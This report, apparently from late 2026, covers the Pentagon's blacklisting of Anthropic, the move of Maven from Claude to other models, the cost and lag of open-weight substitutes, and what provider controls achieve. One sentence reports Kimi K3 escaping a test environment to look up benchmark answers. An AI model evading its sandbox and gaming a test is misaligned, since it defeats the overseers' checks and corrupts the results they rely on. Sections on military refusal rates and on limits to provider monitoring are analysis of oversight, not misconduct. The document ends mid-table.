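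Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Lin ruled for the company on 26 March and again on 27 August. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and broken a procurement law, but that the department was free to choose another vendor. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit heard the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation, in an order far more sympathetic to the government than Lin's first ruling, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* noted. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model would shut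 down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The courts could reach different results because the two laws set different requirements for a ban, as Deutscher (2026) explained in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, according to the latest report on it, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), which predicted that the court would probably grant it. As last reported before December, the exclusion therefore still stood under the 2018 law.

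### Finding and testing replacements

The department had begun arranging to use other models before the deadline. xAI had recently agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems, although Axios' sources doubted it would be an equivalent replacement for Claude. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of Anthropic being blacklisted. In early March, Michael was trying to get Google's models approved. He said he wanted all of these companies on the same terms because he needed redundancy.

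Getting the models into use took much longer. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products that forces were using in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Such delays come from the approvals and tests that slow the introduction of any new model on a classified network.

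Colonel Arlon Smith, director of the Marine Corps's Project Dynamis, said on 20 March, three weeks after Trump's order, that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Forces elsewhere still depended on Claude in combat, and removing a tool in the middle of a campaign is harder than deciding against it for future work.

Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported on 8 June that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude across its classified systems. That was 101 days after Trump's order and more than halfway to the September deadline. The department had suppliers from the first day, so a shortage of willing companies can't explain why the replacement was taking months.

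### What had to change in Maven

Two reports from early March seem to conflict on how hard it would be to replace Claude. In Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, two people familiar with Maven said it used multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's technology. One said Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its software. Reuters couldn't determine how long this would take. The source close to Palantir who spoke to Scientific American had called the swap itself simple.

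Both claims can be true because they describe different layers of the system. Selecting an approved model from Palantir's menu is quick, but the prompts and workflows built on top may depend on Claude's typical behavior or the format of its answers. If the new model answers differently, a workflow may fail or, worse, continue with a poor answer.

Suppose the vehicle depot had 40 saved workflows, and an engineer needed half a day to test and repair each one. Changing the model's name would take minutes, but testing and repairing the workflows would take one engineer 20 working days, or four days for a team of five. The administrator would call the change simple, while the engineers would say they were rebuilding part of the system. This calculation can't be done for Maven because no one has published its number of workflows.

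Testing takes longer if users can choose among several new models. If the depot offers four models and promises that every workflow will run on each of them, the team of five engineers has 160 combinations to test, which would take 16 working days. The Pentagon wanted several suppliers so that it would never again depend on one, and this probably made the change slower than a one-for-one replacement. An integrator can reduce the testing by approving only one or two models for each important workflow.

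The Reuters report leaves some doubt about how much of Maven depended on Claude. It describes prompts and workflows built using "Anthropic's Claude code", which may refer to the coding agent Claude Code. Programs written with a coding agent's help can run without it, so Palantir could have left them in place and maintained them with another tool. But a workflow that sends requests to Claude stops working when Claude is removed. The source who expected rebuilding presumably meant at least some workflows that sent such requests.

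Government contractors faced the same uncertainty in their own products. Some contained Claude, and others were only built with varying degrees of help from it. Lawyers told Reuters they expected large contractors such as Lockheed Martin to remove Anthropic's tools even though the ban might fail in court.

Palantir also had to consider how readily each new model refused requests. The commercial Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention refused some prompts because it was not Claude Gov, the version Anthropic had made for national security users. A rival's ordinary commercial model might refuse some of the requests Claude Gov had accepted, so the department needed suppliers to adapt their models for government use. Vincent describes the models the department later added to GenAI.mil as tuned for government. That platform is unclassified, but the need for such tuning would be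 at least as great in targeting software.

The rest of Maven, including its map, intelligence feeds and computer-vision models, does not depend on Claude and needed no rebuilding.

### When Maven stopped using Claude

On 10 September Michael told Vincent and other reporters that about 90% of the department's classified work had moved to other models. He said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the department was on track to finish by the end of the month.

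The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Its sources, who included former military personnel and contractors, said that Claude had still been in use for data analysis the week before. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) identifies Maven as the system through which the department had used Claude to analyse intelligence. A Russian-language account, hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026), adds that the department confirmed in an official statement that it had stopped using the tools. These reports suggest that Claude was in Maven until about the start of October.

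Sankar gave a third account in an interview with CBS, which broadcast part of it on 11 October (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). He said that the Pentagon had "already" replaced Claude, with no operational impact (Stan, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, 2026). He also said that the department now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that application builders chose among them. This list covers the whole department, whereas Michael had mentioned only ChatGPT and Grok for Maven itself.

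How long Maven took to change over after Trump's order depends on which account is right. If "months ago" means at least two months, Maven had changed over by about 10 July, 133 days after the order. It is unlikely to have done so before 17 April, because Stanley estimated that it would take more than a month before the transition could start. The change would therefore have come between 7 and 19 weeks after the order, or between 14 and 19 weeks if the tests that Tech Times described in June included Maven.

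| Account | State of the change | Date | Days after 27 February | Compared with the 2 September deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael | All Maven work moved | By about 10 July | 133 or fewer | At least 54 days early |
| Michael | About 90% of classified work moved | 10 September | 195 | 8 days late and unfinished |
| Michael's forecast | All classified work moved | 30 September | 215 | 28 days late |
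| BBC and its sources | Claude in use the week before, then stopped | 28 September to 5 October | 213 to 220 | 26 to 33 days late |
| Sankar | Claude already replaced | By 11 October | 226 or fewer | No more than 39 days late |

The accounts agree fairly well on when the department as a whole finished replacing Claude. Michael expected to finish by the end of September, the BBC reported that the replacement was complete a few days later, and Sankar confirmed it the following weekend. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean report on the BBC's story, puts the delay at about two months after an end-of-August target and attributes it to Claude's presence in several systems. However, only 35 days passed between 31 August and the BBC's report.

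Michael's account does conflict with that of the BBC's sources on Maven, where the two are at least 80 days apart. Palantir may have moved the main workflows by July but left Claude available to some users. An official could then say that Maven had changed over, while a contractor could still find people using Claude in it. This would fit Palantir's platform, where adding a new model to a menu does not remove the old one.

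The BBC's sources may also have been describing another system. Michael conceded in September that about a tenth of the classified work had not yet moved, and "data analysis" is broad enough to cover work outside Maven. Former personnel may have got their information second-hand. A partial change seems the most likely explanation, because it would mean nobody was wrong about what they saw, but no public record confirms it.

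Each speaker also had something at stake. Michael had led the negotiations and written the four-page memorandum that the government used to justify the designation. He spoke 15 days before the D.C. Circuit ruled on the designation, and a quick and painless change made his decision look better. But his position gave him access to the department's figures, and he admitted that some of the work was unfinished after the deadline.

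Sankar represents a company whose Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion. He told CBS that the ability to choose and switch models had been driving Palantir's commercial growth, so a smooth replacement at the Pentagon also helps the company market its products. In late October he said Palantir had since put a lot of work into letting customers swap models safely, which suggests the company had found room for improvement.

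The interests of the BBC's sources are harder to judge because they were anonymous. A contractor who maintained Claude on military systems might lose work when the Pentagon replaced it, while one who worked for a rival might gain some. The sources had less reason than Michael or Sankar to defend how the change had gone, but without their names or roles, nobody outside the BBC can tell how close they were to Maven.

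### Whether the new models did as well

"No operational impact" could mean that Maven never went out of service, or that its users got equally good help from the new models. Uninterrupted service is plausible because Claude stayed available while engineers installed and tested the other models, so Palantir could wait to move each workflow until its replacement was ready. Nobody has published scores showing that the new models helped users equally well.

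Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. In May, however, Federal News Network had reported that military users were reluctant to give up Claude. Some of them may have changed their minds after trying the alternatives, or the two accounts may describe different users.

Even if Michael summarised the users' views accurately, the comparison is probably unfair to Claude because it sets new versions of ChatGPT against whatever version of Claude was on the classified network. The department had ordered Claude's removal in March and had little reason to install later versions. Models improved quickly over those six months, so some of the gain may have come from using a newer model. A fair test would compare each replacement with the version of Claude that the department could have had in September.

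Sankar told CBS that planning 1,000 strikes in a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that with AI one person can do it in four hours. If each of the 50 worked 80 hours, the work fell from 4,000 hours to four. But this compares planning with AI to planning without it, and the gain could come from any part of Maven, including parts that Claude never touched. The figure therefore does not show whether changing the language model helped or hurt.

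There is also no public record of how users adjusted to the new models. If users missed more errors at first, as Kahn had feared, the software would still have kept working, so the increase in missed errors might not be counted as an operational impact unless someone looked for it.

### A buyer with several willing sellers

The Pentagon had unusual advantages as a customer. The president and the defense secretary had both ordered the change, and the department could offer suppliers very large contracts. OpenAI and xAI were ready to sell to it from the start, and Google's models were already available on unclassified systems. The Pentagon's integrator already had a platform that could run several companies' models. Even so, the department finished the replacement about a month after its own deadline. A smaller armed force, or one whose software came from a single company, is unlikely to replace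 a model faster on a classified network.

The department also moved more slowly because it was fighting a war, had relied on a single model and was adding several suppliers at once. Seven months is therefore a poor estimate of the minimum time needed to replace a model. It also includes any time the department chose to take while Claude was still working.

That overlap depended partly on Anthropic. Amodei had offered a smooth transition, and the company could not technically disable the models already on the department's networks. The case gives no direct evidence of how Maven would have functioned if Claude had stopped working on 27 February, as Michael feared it might. In March, the department was still more than a month away from starting to use anything else in Iran.

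The case also does not show what would happen if every supplier refused. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns, and several of them later signed agreements, although OpenAI soon added limits on surveillance to its agreement. If OpenAI, xAI and Google had all insisted on Anthropic's two restrictions, the department would have had to accept them, try to compel a company under the Defense Production Act, or look for a model it could run without a provider's agreement.

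## Open-weight models run locally as the replacement

If every provider had turned the Pentagon down in 2026, the department could still have downloaded an open-weight model with no agreement beyond the licence. Its scaffolds could have sent the model the same kinds of request as before. The main cost is hardware, and the strongest open models need a lot of it.

### No account to close

The maker of a downloaded model can't close an account, retire a version or change the terms. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) notes that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The depot could run the same file for ten years, but if it rented the machines, the cloud company could still cut it off.

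The depot's prompts and replies also stay on its own network. Its gateway may log them, but the model's maker never learns what the depot asked or how often. This would have changed less for the Pentagon than for most companies, because Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude on classified networks either. The larger change would have been no longer needing a contract with the model's maker.

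Open-weight models come with licences. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a custom licence rather than a standard open-source one. But a maker that can't see who is using its model has to hear about a violation from someone else and then find a court that can enforce the licence. A large American contractor will usually obey a licence because it can be sued, but a foreign army has little reason to.

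The user also takes over work that a provider would have done, such as fixing faults and watching for misuse. That August, K3 broke out of a test environment and went online to look for a benchmark's answers. A team running such a model as an agent has to limit the model's network access and monitor it for misbehavior.

### How much memory the weights take

An inference server has to hold the whole model in fast memory, usually on graphics processors (GPUs):

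memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Developers usually train models with two bytes per parameter. Engineers can then store each parameter in one byte or half a byte (4 bits), often with a small loss of quality.

A model with 30 billion parameters takes 60 GB at two bytes per parameter, which fits on one data-centre GPU with 80 GB. At 4 bits per parameter it takes 15 GB, or nearly 16 GB with the scaling factors the format needs. A gaming card with 24 GB can hold that with about 8 GB left.

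Models of this size are already useful for office work. In the PolyWorkBench results from Li and colleagues, Qwen 3.6 27B scored 0.801 in Claude Code, level with Claude Opus 4.7 but 0.12 below Opus 4.8. In Hermes, it scored about 0.06 below Opus 4.7. Anthropic has released stronger models since, and storing Qwen at 4 bits might lower its score. Still, the depot could probably get a decent morning summary from a desktop computer with one graphics card.

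The leading open-weight model at the end of 2026 needs far more. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training, so the memory figures for K3 should apply to both. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, mostly stored at 4 bits:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 TB

The actual file is 1.56 TB, according to Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents GPUs. The difference comes from the scaling factors and from parts of the model that Moonshot stores at higher precision.

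vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs or eight of AMD's MI355X. The model "can barely fit" in a single server of eight B300s, which have about 2.3 TB of memory between them. With the previous B200 chips it needs at least 16. Hyperstack got it running on 32 older H100s in four machines, for $64 an hour at the discounted rate for capacity that the company can take back.

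K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token. It selects 16 of its 896 groups of parameters, called experts, according to Moonshot AI's data sheet, *Kimi K3*. This makes K3 much faster than its size suggests, but it doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the next token may use different experts.

A buyer can also choose a mid-sized model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes one with 552 billion main parameters and another 196 billion in a lookup memory. At half a byte per parameter, the total would be about 374 GB, which could fit in the 640 GB of memory on a server with eight 80 GB GPUs.

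### Why many users and long jobs cost so much more

As a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store, the key-value cache, makes up most of the working memory. In a common design its size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

Suppose the depot's 30-billion-parameter model has 64 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and its cache uses two bytes per number. Each token then takes 262,144 bytes of cache, or about a quarter of a megabyte. The weights take 16 GB however many people use the model, but every conversation needs its own cache.

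| Use | Weights | Cache | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query of 8,000 tokens | 16 GB | 2 GB | 18 GB |
| One agent run that reaches 104,000 tokens | 16 GB | 27 GB | 43 GB |
| Ten such runs at once | 16 GB | 273 GB | 289 GB |

The gaming card can handle the single query but not the agent run. Ten agent runs would need four data-centre GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

Long runs also take more computing. For example, an agent might start with a 5,000-token prompt and send 100 requests, with each request after the first adding 1,000 tokens of history. If the server keeps the cache in memory between requests, the model processes each token once, for a total of 104,000. If the server discards the cache after every request, the model has to process the whole history each time, for a total of 5.45 million tokens.

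Cache space can be very limited with a very large model. According to Hyperstack's logs, 32 GPUs running K3 had cache space for 140,352 tokens and accepted at most 49 requests at a time, which leaves an average of about 2,900 tokens per request. One agent with a history of 100,000 tokens would take up 71% of the cache. If the $64 hourly price were divided by share of the cache, that agent would account for about $46, while each of 49 short requests splitting the cache equally would account for about $1.30.

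Hyperstack advertises K3's full million-token window on this setup. The server accepts that setting, but a prompt of that length would need more than seven times the cache space shown in the log. An operator could free some more memory, but not nearly enough. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more processors, which makes sense for a service with many users.

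Newer designs are reducing the memory that the cache needs. Most of K3's layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a cache that grows with every token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes per token for the part of its cache that covers the whole history, so a million tokens take less than 1 GB. The depot's example model would need 262 GB for the same history. An organisation planning to use agents should compare cache sizes as well as parameter counts.

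Running a model locally is cheap for one analyst with occasional questions. Serving Maven's more than 100,000 users would take a data centre, and the Pentagon already says it lacks secure computing power.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models trail closed ones. He took an open model's score on the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

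Raschka used the Progress Index because Artificial Analysis designed it for comparisons over time. The company's better-known Intelligence Index is for comparing current models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index combines nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The tests change between versions, so scores from September and December may not be comparable.

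The research group Epoch AI compares models using its own aggregate measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May it found that the best open models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January, or 8 ECI points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its estimate the previous October was around three months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from the testing organisation METR to compare the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete, and found that open models lagged by about 4.4 months. Closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If a closed model succeeds at 12-hour tasks half the time, an open one would do as well on tasks of about seven hours. The difference may not matter for a job that takes 20 minutes.

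| Measure | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Progress Index | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Best models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks | Fit to METR data, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch's index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
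| Nine public benchmarks | Models up to the comparison date | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | Models up to the comparison date | 8–10 months |

The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, which compared public tests with tests whose questions are secret. Developers can train models on public tests, deliberately or not, and the result suggests that open models' developers benefit more from this. If so, the shorter lags in the table somewhat understate how far behind open models are. The hacking figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Decoder reported that Britain's AI Security Institute put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

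An open model's lag behind closed models can change in days without changing in points, and vice versa. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. A month later it was 93 days behind, although its score hadn't changed, because no better open model had come out. When a company releases a stronger closed model, the gap in points grows, but the date on which a closed model first reached the open model's level stays the same.

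Even when the gap in scores is small, the lag can be several months. In a comparison by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier.

Points on different scales aren't comparable. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the Progress Index in December, and the best open model in September was three points behind on the Intelligence Index, but this doesn't mean the gap grew tenfold.

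Refusals and safeguards can also lower a closed model's score without showing that it lacks the ability. When Moonshot ran Claude Fable 5 on 80 coding tasks, some of them about security, there were 14 cases in which the model refused or its safeguards intervened and passed the task to a fallback. A military customer with a special version like Claude Gov might see fewer refusals, so for that customer the gap between closed and open-weight models could be wider than the public scores suggest.

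An integrator could probably put K3 into an existing coding scaffold without losing much performance. Moonshot recommends its own scaffold, but on the company's internal test K3 scored 73.7 in Claude Code and 72.9 in Moonshot's scaffold. The existing scaffold would have to send K3's earlier reasoning back with each request, because Moonshot trained the model with that reasoning included.

None of these measures covers intelligence analysis or military planning. For a US agency that rules out Chinese models, the relevant figure is Ergo's six months rather than Kimi's three. The leading scores all belong to very large models. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag for models that fit on a consumer graphics card at a year or less.

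### Removing an ability before release

The maker of an open-weight model can't block requests after release, so it has to decide beforehand what the model should be unable to do. For example, AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data, amid fears that more autonomous AI would make hacking easier.

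Constantin reports the effect on Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, so the cuts roughly doubled the failure rate.

But the older K3 had solved only 33.3%. Without the cuts, the new training would have added 57.2 points, and the released model kept 47.7 of them, or 83%. Moonshot's cuts made the released model less dangerous than it could have been, but it was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

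This is likely because exploiting a flaw mostly takes ordinary programming skill. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A model that good at reading and running code can work out a lot about attacks without being taught. Moonshot reported that score only for the released model, so it doesn't show whether the cuts made K3.1 Pro worse at normal coding.

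Removing an ability that matters for military planning would probably be harder. A planner needs a model that can read reports, compare options and track supplies, and so does the depot. A developer could leave texts on weapons and tactics out of the training data, but the user could supply some of that information in the prompt.

One developer's restraint also has little effect if other developers don't exercise it. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same hacking tasks, and anyone who finds K3.1 Pro too limited can download the DeepSeek model instead.

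### Military users so far

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic brought new attention to small defence companies. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported in April that Smack Technologies, which had 19 employees, and EdgeRunner AI were getting calls from generals, combatant commanders and investors. Tyler Sweatt, the head of Second Front, a company that helps others get onto secure Pentagon networks, described a "massive increase in demand". All three companies have something to sell, and the calls may not lead to contracts, so the report is good evidence of interest but little evidence of use.

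EdgeRunner builds assistants that run on a soldier's own device without a network connection. In October 2025 it described a model it had made by further training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on military documents. At 4 bits per weight, a model of that size takes about 10 GB, which fits on a good laptop. OpenAI had released gpt-oss-20b in August, so EdgeRunner trained and tested its version within three months, though that does not include the time needed to get it approved and delivered to a unit.

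In the best-known Chinese case, researchers used an American model, Meta's Llama 2 13B, to build ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Reuters reported on their paper in November 2024 and some of the researchers were from the army's Academy of Military Science. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had few ways to enforce them. Days after the report, Meta made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors, which had held back from using Llama because of the terms.

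By 2025, Chinese military buyers were more interested in Chinese models. Reuters found about a dozen tenders from that year mentioning DeepSeek and one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco also presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek.

A paper shows that researchers built and tested something, a tender shows what a buyer wants, and a vehicle at a launch shows what a company hopes to sell. None of these proves that a military unit relies on the model. These sources probably also miss a lot of use, because an army running a model on a closed network has no reason to announce it, and the model's maker can't detect it.

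The move from Llama to DeepSeek may not be a replacement like the Pentagon's, because the ChatBIT researchers and the buyers behind the tenders may be unconnected. The reports show that Chinese military interest followed the best Chinese models within about a year. They don't show that anyone replaced one model with another in a working system, so they give no evidence of how long that takes.

### Do restrictions push military users towards open weights?

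In March 2026, as the Pentagon was formally designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* discussed what the dispute would mean for open models. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, called open weights "the insurance policy" against a fight between governments and AI companies. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, agreed that the dispute made them more attractive but didn't know who would pay for them.

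Ball's argument is about trust. Foreign officials had already told him they feared Washington might switch off the American models behind their public services. The designation gave them another reason to worry, and gave American companies one too. Any customer who relies on a commercial provider can lose access to its models if the provider falls out with the government, a risk customers avoid by keeping a model's weights on their own servers.

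Lambert's doubts were about money. Ai2 can train decent models on a budget of around $100 million, but he expected the cost of leading models to rise towards a trillion dollars. Companies sometimes give away one product to sell another, but he knew of none that had done so with something this expensive. Selling open models to run on customers' own machines isn't much of a business either, because providers can install closed models there too, as Anthropic had done on the Pentagon's classified networks. The two discussed billionaires, groups of companies and sovereign wealth funds as possible backers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) still treated the long-term question as more about economics than ability.

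Both men also expected closed models to pull further ahead. So far, Raschka's figures don't show this for the best open models. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in early 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. All three are Chinese, however. Ergo, an American model, was 175 days behind at its release, so an American buyer that wants a domestic open model has more reason to share their pessimism.

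Amazon did publish Ergo, though, and NVIDIA publishes its Nemotron models. Amazon rents out computers and NVIDIA sells chips, so both can earn money when customers run a free model. Lambert thought this strategy would become too expensive, and it still may, but companies were paying for it in December 2026.

Lambert also objected that weights are of little use without the scaffold, tools and people to run them, and guessed that a very large open model would need about 80 servers costing $100,000 a day. This objection is weaker for military users, because the Pentagon already has Palantir's scaffold and tools. Hyperstack also later ran K3 on four servers for about $1,500 a day, though only for a few dozen short requests at a time.

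The Pentagon's actions in 2026 only modestly support Ball's side. The department mainly turned to other closed providers, who were willing and had better models, and by Sankar's account Nemotron was one option among several. When one company imposes a restriction, a large customer seems to turn first to its competitors, as long as one of them will sell. Open weights are more attractive to a customer that no provider will serve, or to a government that doesn't trust Washington to leave its service running.

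## What controls on one provider or one model achieve

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI, xAI and Google were all willing to sell. Any provider that limits the use of its model has to expect other providers to offer a replacement, and so does a government that restricts a single model. Whether such a control achieves anything depends on where the model runs and what the control was meant to do.

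### Four controls, on the provider's servers and off them

A provider can set terms of use, train its model to refuse some requests, monitor accounts, and withdraw access. The table shows how well each control works when the model moves into a closed government network, and when the customer switches its scaffold to another company's model.

| Control | On the provider's servers | Inside a government network | After repointing |
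|---|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | A contract, backed by monitoring | A contract only | The new provider's terms apply |
| Trained refusals | Work | Work | The new model's refusals apply |
| Account monitoring | The provider can see requests and block some | The provider sees nothing | Ends |
| Withdrawal of access | Immediate | The provider can only withhold new versions | No effect |

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's platform partners were looser than its commercial terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but kept the two disputed limits. A provider usually enforces its terms by detecting breaches and closing accounts, but Anthropic could do neither on a classified network.

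An unenforceable term can still restrain a customer, because the customer's own lawyers tell staff what the contract allows. Pentagon officials spent three months negotiating over two such terms, which suggests they expected the terms to bind them. But Amodei told the department he knew of no case in which the terms had obstructed an operation, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its D.C. Circuit case. The terms may have mattered more for future plans, or as a matter of principle, than for what the military was doing at the time.

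The two sides also disagreed about exceptions. According to Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Michael later described this as an "approval role" in operations, which Anthropic denies ever wanting. A commander could reasonably object to calling a supplier in the middle of an operation, even if the supplier always said yes.

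Trained refusals are part of the model's parameters, so they work wherever the model runs. Anthropic can shape them only before delivery. For example, it trained Claude Gov to handle classified documents that the commercial Claude might refuse. The cloud companies and the department then test each new version with prompts that imitate real tasks, which gives the department a chance to find unwanted refusals and reject the version.

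Refusals are also a poor way to enforce the two limits Anthropic cared about. A request to match names across two lists looks much the same whether the lists cover ten suspects or a whole city. Mass surveillance is a pattern across many requests, and a model that receives them one at a time may have no reason to refuse any of them.

A provider can detect such patterns by monitoring a model that runs on its own servers. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Anthropic could not monitor the Pentagon's use this way, so it lost no monitoring when the Pentagon changed models. A provider can no longer monitor a customer who leaves an ordinary commercial account.

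The government's account of what Anthropic could withdraw changed during the lawsuits. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that the company would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. Anthropic can't change a model it has already delivered and has to train and deliver a new one. In its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, the D.C. Circuit asked whether the company could affect its models before or after delivery. It also noted that the department relied on Anthropic for regular updates, according to the text in The Volokh Conspiracy.

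A provider that wants to withdraw from a closed network can only stop supplying new versions. The old version keeps working, and its users gradually fall behind as better models come out elsewhere. Anthropic did not do this, and instead offered the department its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the handover took.

### How often models refuse military questions

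Repointing a scaffold to another model replaces the old model's refusals with the new one's, and the new model may refuse more. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions. US Army veterans wrote the questions, which are ones that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. The table gives the percentage of questions that some of the models answered, deflected (by changing the subject or replying in generalities) or refused. In the remaining cases, the reply was blank or the model lacked the information.

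| Model | Answered | Deflected | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 25.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1 | 0.3 | 41.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 6.5 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 3.0 | 54.6 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 45.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 12.8 | 45.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6 | 0.2 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 95.2 |
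| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 0.0 | 98.2 |

A customer that switched from Claude 4.5 Opus to GPT-5.2 would have received about 9 answers instead of about 87. OpenAI's public models refused far more often than Anthropic's on this test, although Michael had worried that a refusal from Claude might disable software during a raid. The test used ordinary commercial versions, and the military's versions may behave quite differently.

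Knowing the provider does not reliably predict how often a model refuses. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, refused twice as often when it reasoned before answering. If an organisation offers models from several providers, its users can also try a second model when the first refuses. If those models include Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, users can get answers to at least 58% of these questions, however strict the other models are. One provider's trained refusals therefore restrict such an organisation very little, unless the other models refuse the same things.

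The rates are high partly because of how the veterans chose the questions. FitzGerald and colleagues also work for EdgeRunner AI, which benefits if general-purpose models look unsuitable for soldiers. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and no model refused more than 1.7% of them. GPT-5 Mini, which took both tests, refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions.

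Johns and colleagues had screened out violent wording, and picking a multiple-choice answer is much milder than explaining a tactic. Real military work includes both kinds of request. Suppose that 5% of a planning staff's requests resemble the veterans' questions and that models refuse 1% of the rest. Claude 4.5 Opus would then refuse about 3.2% of all requests and GPT-5.2 about 5.7%. Most users would rarely notice the difference, but the refusals would fall mainly on the most sensitive work. The few refusals in the test by Johns and colleagues also tended to come on serious questions, such as when a unit may engage a target or how it must treat detainees.

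### Five aims, and which of them substitution defeats

A provider or government may use a control to deny a capability, impose a condition on its use, see what users do, gain time, or avoid taking part. People who call a control a failure often have only one of these purposes in mind.

Suppose the depot's provider forbids customers from using its model to track individual employees, and the depot switches to a provider with no such rule. The table shows how the switch affects each aim.

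| Aim | What the old provider wanted | After the depot changes models |
|---|---|---|
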